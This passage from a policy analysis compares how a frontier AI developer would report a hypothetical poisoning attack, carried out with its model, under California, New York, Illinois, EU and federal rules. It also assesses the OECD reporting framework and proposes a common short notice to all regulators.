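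The company would do best to ask the court immediately for permission to file a confidential report, and to record when it asked. If permission came after 10 March, the New York report would be late. New York bases its penalties on the severity of the violation, so a short delay while the court considered the request would be weak grounds for a large fine.

### Other filings the attack could cause

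Illinois could require another report by 10 March, because it allows 72 hours, as New York does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to send the report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Act also has its own clause making its duties additional to those under other laws.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties, including independent audits, begin a year later. The section on incident reports has no such delay, so it should apply to the March attack. The company would then have to notify three American offices by 10 March and Cal OES by 22 March.

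Article 73 of the EU AI Act could require a separate report if the attacker had used a high-risk system, but not in March 2027, when the rules that classify such systems will not yet apply.

A company listed in the United States would have to discuss the attack in its periodic reports if the attack or resulting lawsuits were material to investors. A company listed in the EU must publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible. These disclosures are public, unlike the incident reports, so the company would need to check its wording with the police, particularly if an accomplice was still free.

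### How a federal report could replace state reports

In California and New York, each state's office may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting requirements. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to those requirements or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to the state.

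A developer can comply with the state's reporting duty by meeting the federal standard instead, but it must first declare to the state that it intends to do so. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it breaks state law. An otherwise voluntary federal guidance document would therefore become enforceable against a developer that chose to rely on it.

A developer using a federal standard must still send the New York office a copy of its report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES might never see a report on the hypothetical attack unless federal officials shared it. Its annual summary could then omit the most serious incident of the year. New York's rule avoids this problem with almost no extra work for the developer.

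The states might not accept the same federal standard. A federal rule that allowed 15 days would match California's deadline but would be hard to call substantially equivalent to New York's 72 hours. Illinois would be harder still to satisfy, because it accepts only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. A company could therefore file a federal report instead of California's and still have to file separately in New York and Illinois.

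Neither California nor New York appears to have designated a federal standard. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins, writing about the similar provision in Illinois, treated a suitable federal framework as something the administration might adopt later. President Trump's June executive order created only a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Even if a suitable standard appeared in January 2027, California and New York would each have to adopt a regulation before a developer could rely on it, and doing so by March would be difficult.

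An EU report cannot replace a state filing, because the state provisions allow only federal standards as a substitute. The AI Act has no provision for accepting an American report either. The company can still reuse text from the EU report. For a Californian filing, it would need to add an explanation of why the attack is a critical safety incident and state whether the attack involved internal use of the model. It should also remove technical detail that Cal OES does not need.

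### The White House Accord and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

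*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes a two-page accord with four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including chemical and biosecurity threats, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess those controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems. None of these commitments requires a company to report an incident to the government.

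If the hypothetical company had signed the accord, its board committee should hear about the attack, and its auditor might examine why the safeguards failed. That could improve the reports to California, New York and the AI Office, but would not replace any of them. A state also could not sensibly designate the accord as a substitute, because it has no standard for incident reporting.

The White House may yet produce a standard that the states would consider equivalent. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing a federal reporting process, could also propose an equivalent standard, but it might not cover poisonings.

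A state that accepts a federal report as a substitute for its own keeps its law and can revoke the arrangement, whereas federal pre-emption would displace the state requirement even without the state's consent. The FRONTIER Act would do this, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

The administration has also looked for a way to override state laws without a new statute. In December 2025, Trump ordered the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. No such standard appears to be in force. Any attempt to adopt one would probably lead to a lawsuit over whether Congress gave the commission that power, since it mainly regulates telecommunications and broadcasting.

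A company preparing for March 2027 should therefore plan to meet every state deadline. If Congress replaced the state laws, the invented company would file fewer American reports, but it would still have to send the AI Office its report on 17 March.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to make incident reports comparable across countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible questions from four existing databases and classification systems. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four, then added 19 to cover important gaps.

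Only seven of the resulting 29 items are mandatory:

1. a title
2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system was related to it
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. the severity
7. the type of harm

The framework suits misuse reasonably well. For the invented attack, the company could select "overreliance and intentional misuse" as the AI system's link to the incident and "physical" as the type of harm. Optional items cover the country, the number of deaths and injuries, the system's name and version, and the company's response. The framework also has categories for hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, so the company could use it to record a foiled plot that none of the three laws requires a developer to report.

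A report containing only the OECD framework's seven mandatory items would not satisfy California or New York. Both states require the incident's date, which the framework makes optional. The framework also has no item for why an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, or for whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Perset and colleagues wrote that other reporting systems could make more items mandatory.

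The optional item "steps to reproduce the incident" is also dangerous in chemical and biological cases. It would help engineers investigate a faulty recommendation system, but after a poisoning an honest answer could amount to instructions for repeating it. The mandatory request for supporting material carries a similar risk if a company responds by uploading the attacker's conversations. A version for these cases should omit the reproduction steps and accept a description of the evidence in place of the material itself.

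The OECD's policy database lists the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as active and non-binding. Perset and colleagues designed the framework to complement national reporting systems, so sending the OECD a complete report on the attack would not satisfy any of the three laws.

### A common form with separate duties

The case for a common form is strongest in the first few days. On 10 March, the people who understand the attacker's conversations are also needed to repair the safeguards and answer the police, and rewording the same facts for another office takes time from that work. A common form would also reduce accidental contradictions and let the company correct every copy at once.

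California, New York and Illinois will each publish anonymised information about the incidents they have reviewed. If all three include the attack, a reader could count it as three incidents. A shared reference number would prevent this without identifying the company. It would also let the AI Office and the states recognise that they were investigating the same event, if their confidentiality rules allow them to share the number.

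In cybersecurity, governments waited too long to align their reporting rules. In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, and recommended a model form. Perset and colleagues warn that aligning AI reporting systems after countries have built them would also be costly and inefficient. Skadden already describes Illinois's law as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. The rules for incident reports are still manageable, because the three states have copied one another's definitions and nearly all of their forms.

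More governments may soon want reports. In the Carnegie Endowment's November paper, Ziosi and others expect that many will want them "when models cause serious harm within their borders". If ten countries adopted their own forms, a company could spend most of the week after an attack filling them in.

None of this requires sending the report to a single office, and doing so would be a mistake because the offices have different powers. If only a federal agency received the report and did nothing, the others might not know they had any reason to act. Sending each office its own copy takes little effort and guards against that.

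A single form can also collect too much information, because the governments negotiating it might include every question to satisfy everyone. State offices would then receive the detailed analysis of the model's outputs intended for the AI Office, even though they have no use for it.

It would be better if companies first sent the same short notice to every government concerned. The notice would give the date, the place, the known casualties, the model involved, what the company had confirmed and whether the danger was continuing. In the invented case, the company would send it to the AI Office and all the state offices by 10 March. Each government could then ask for the further information its own law required.
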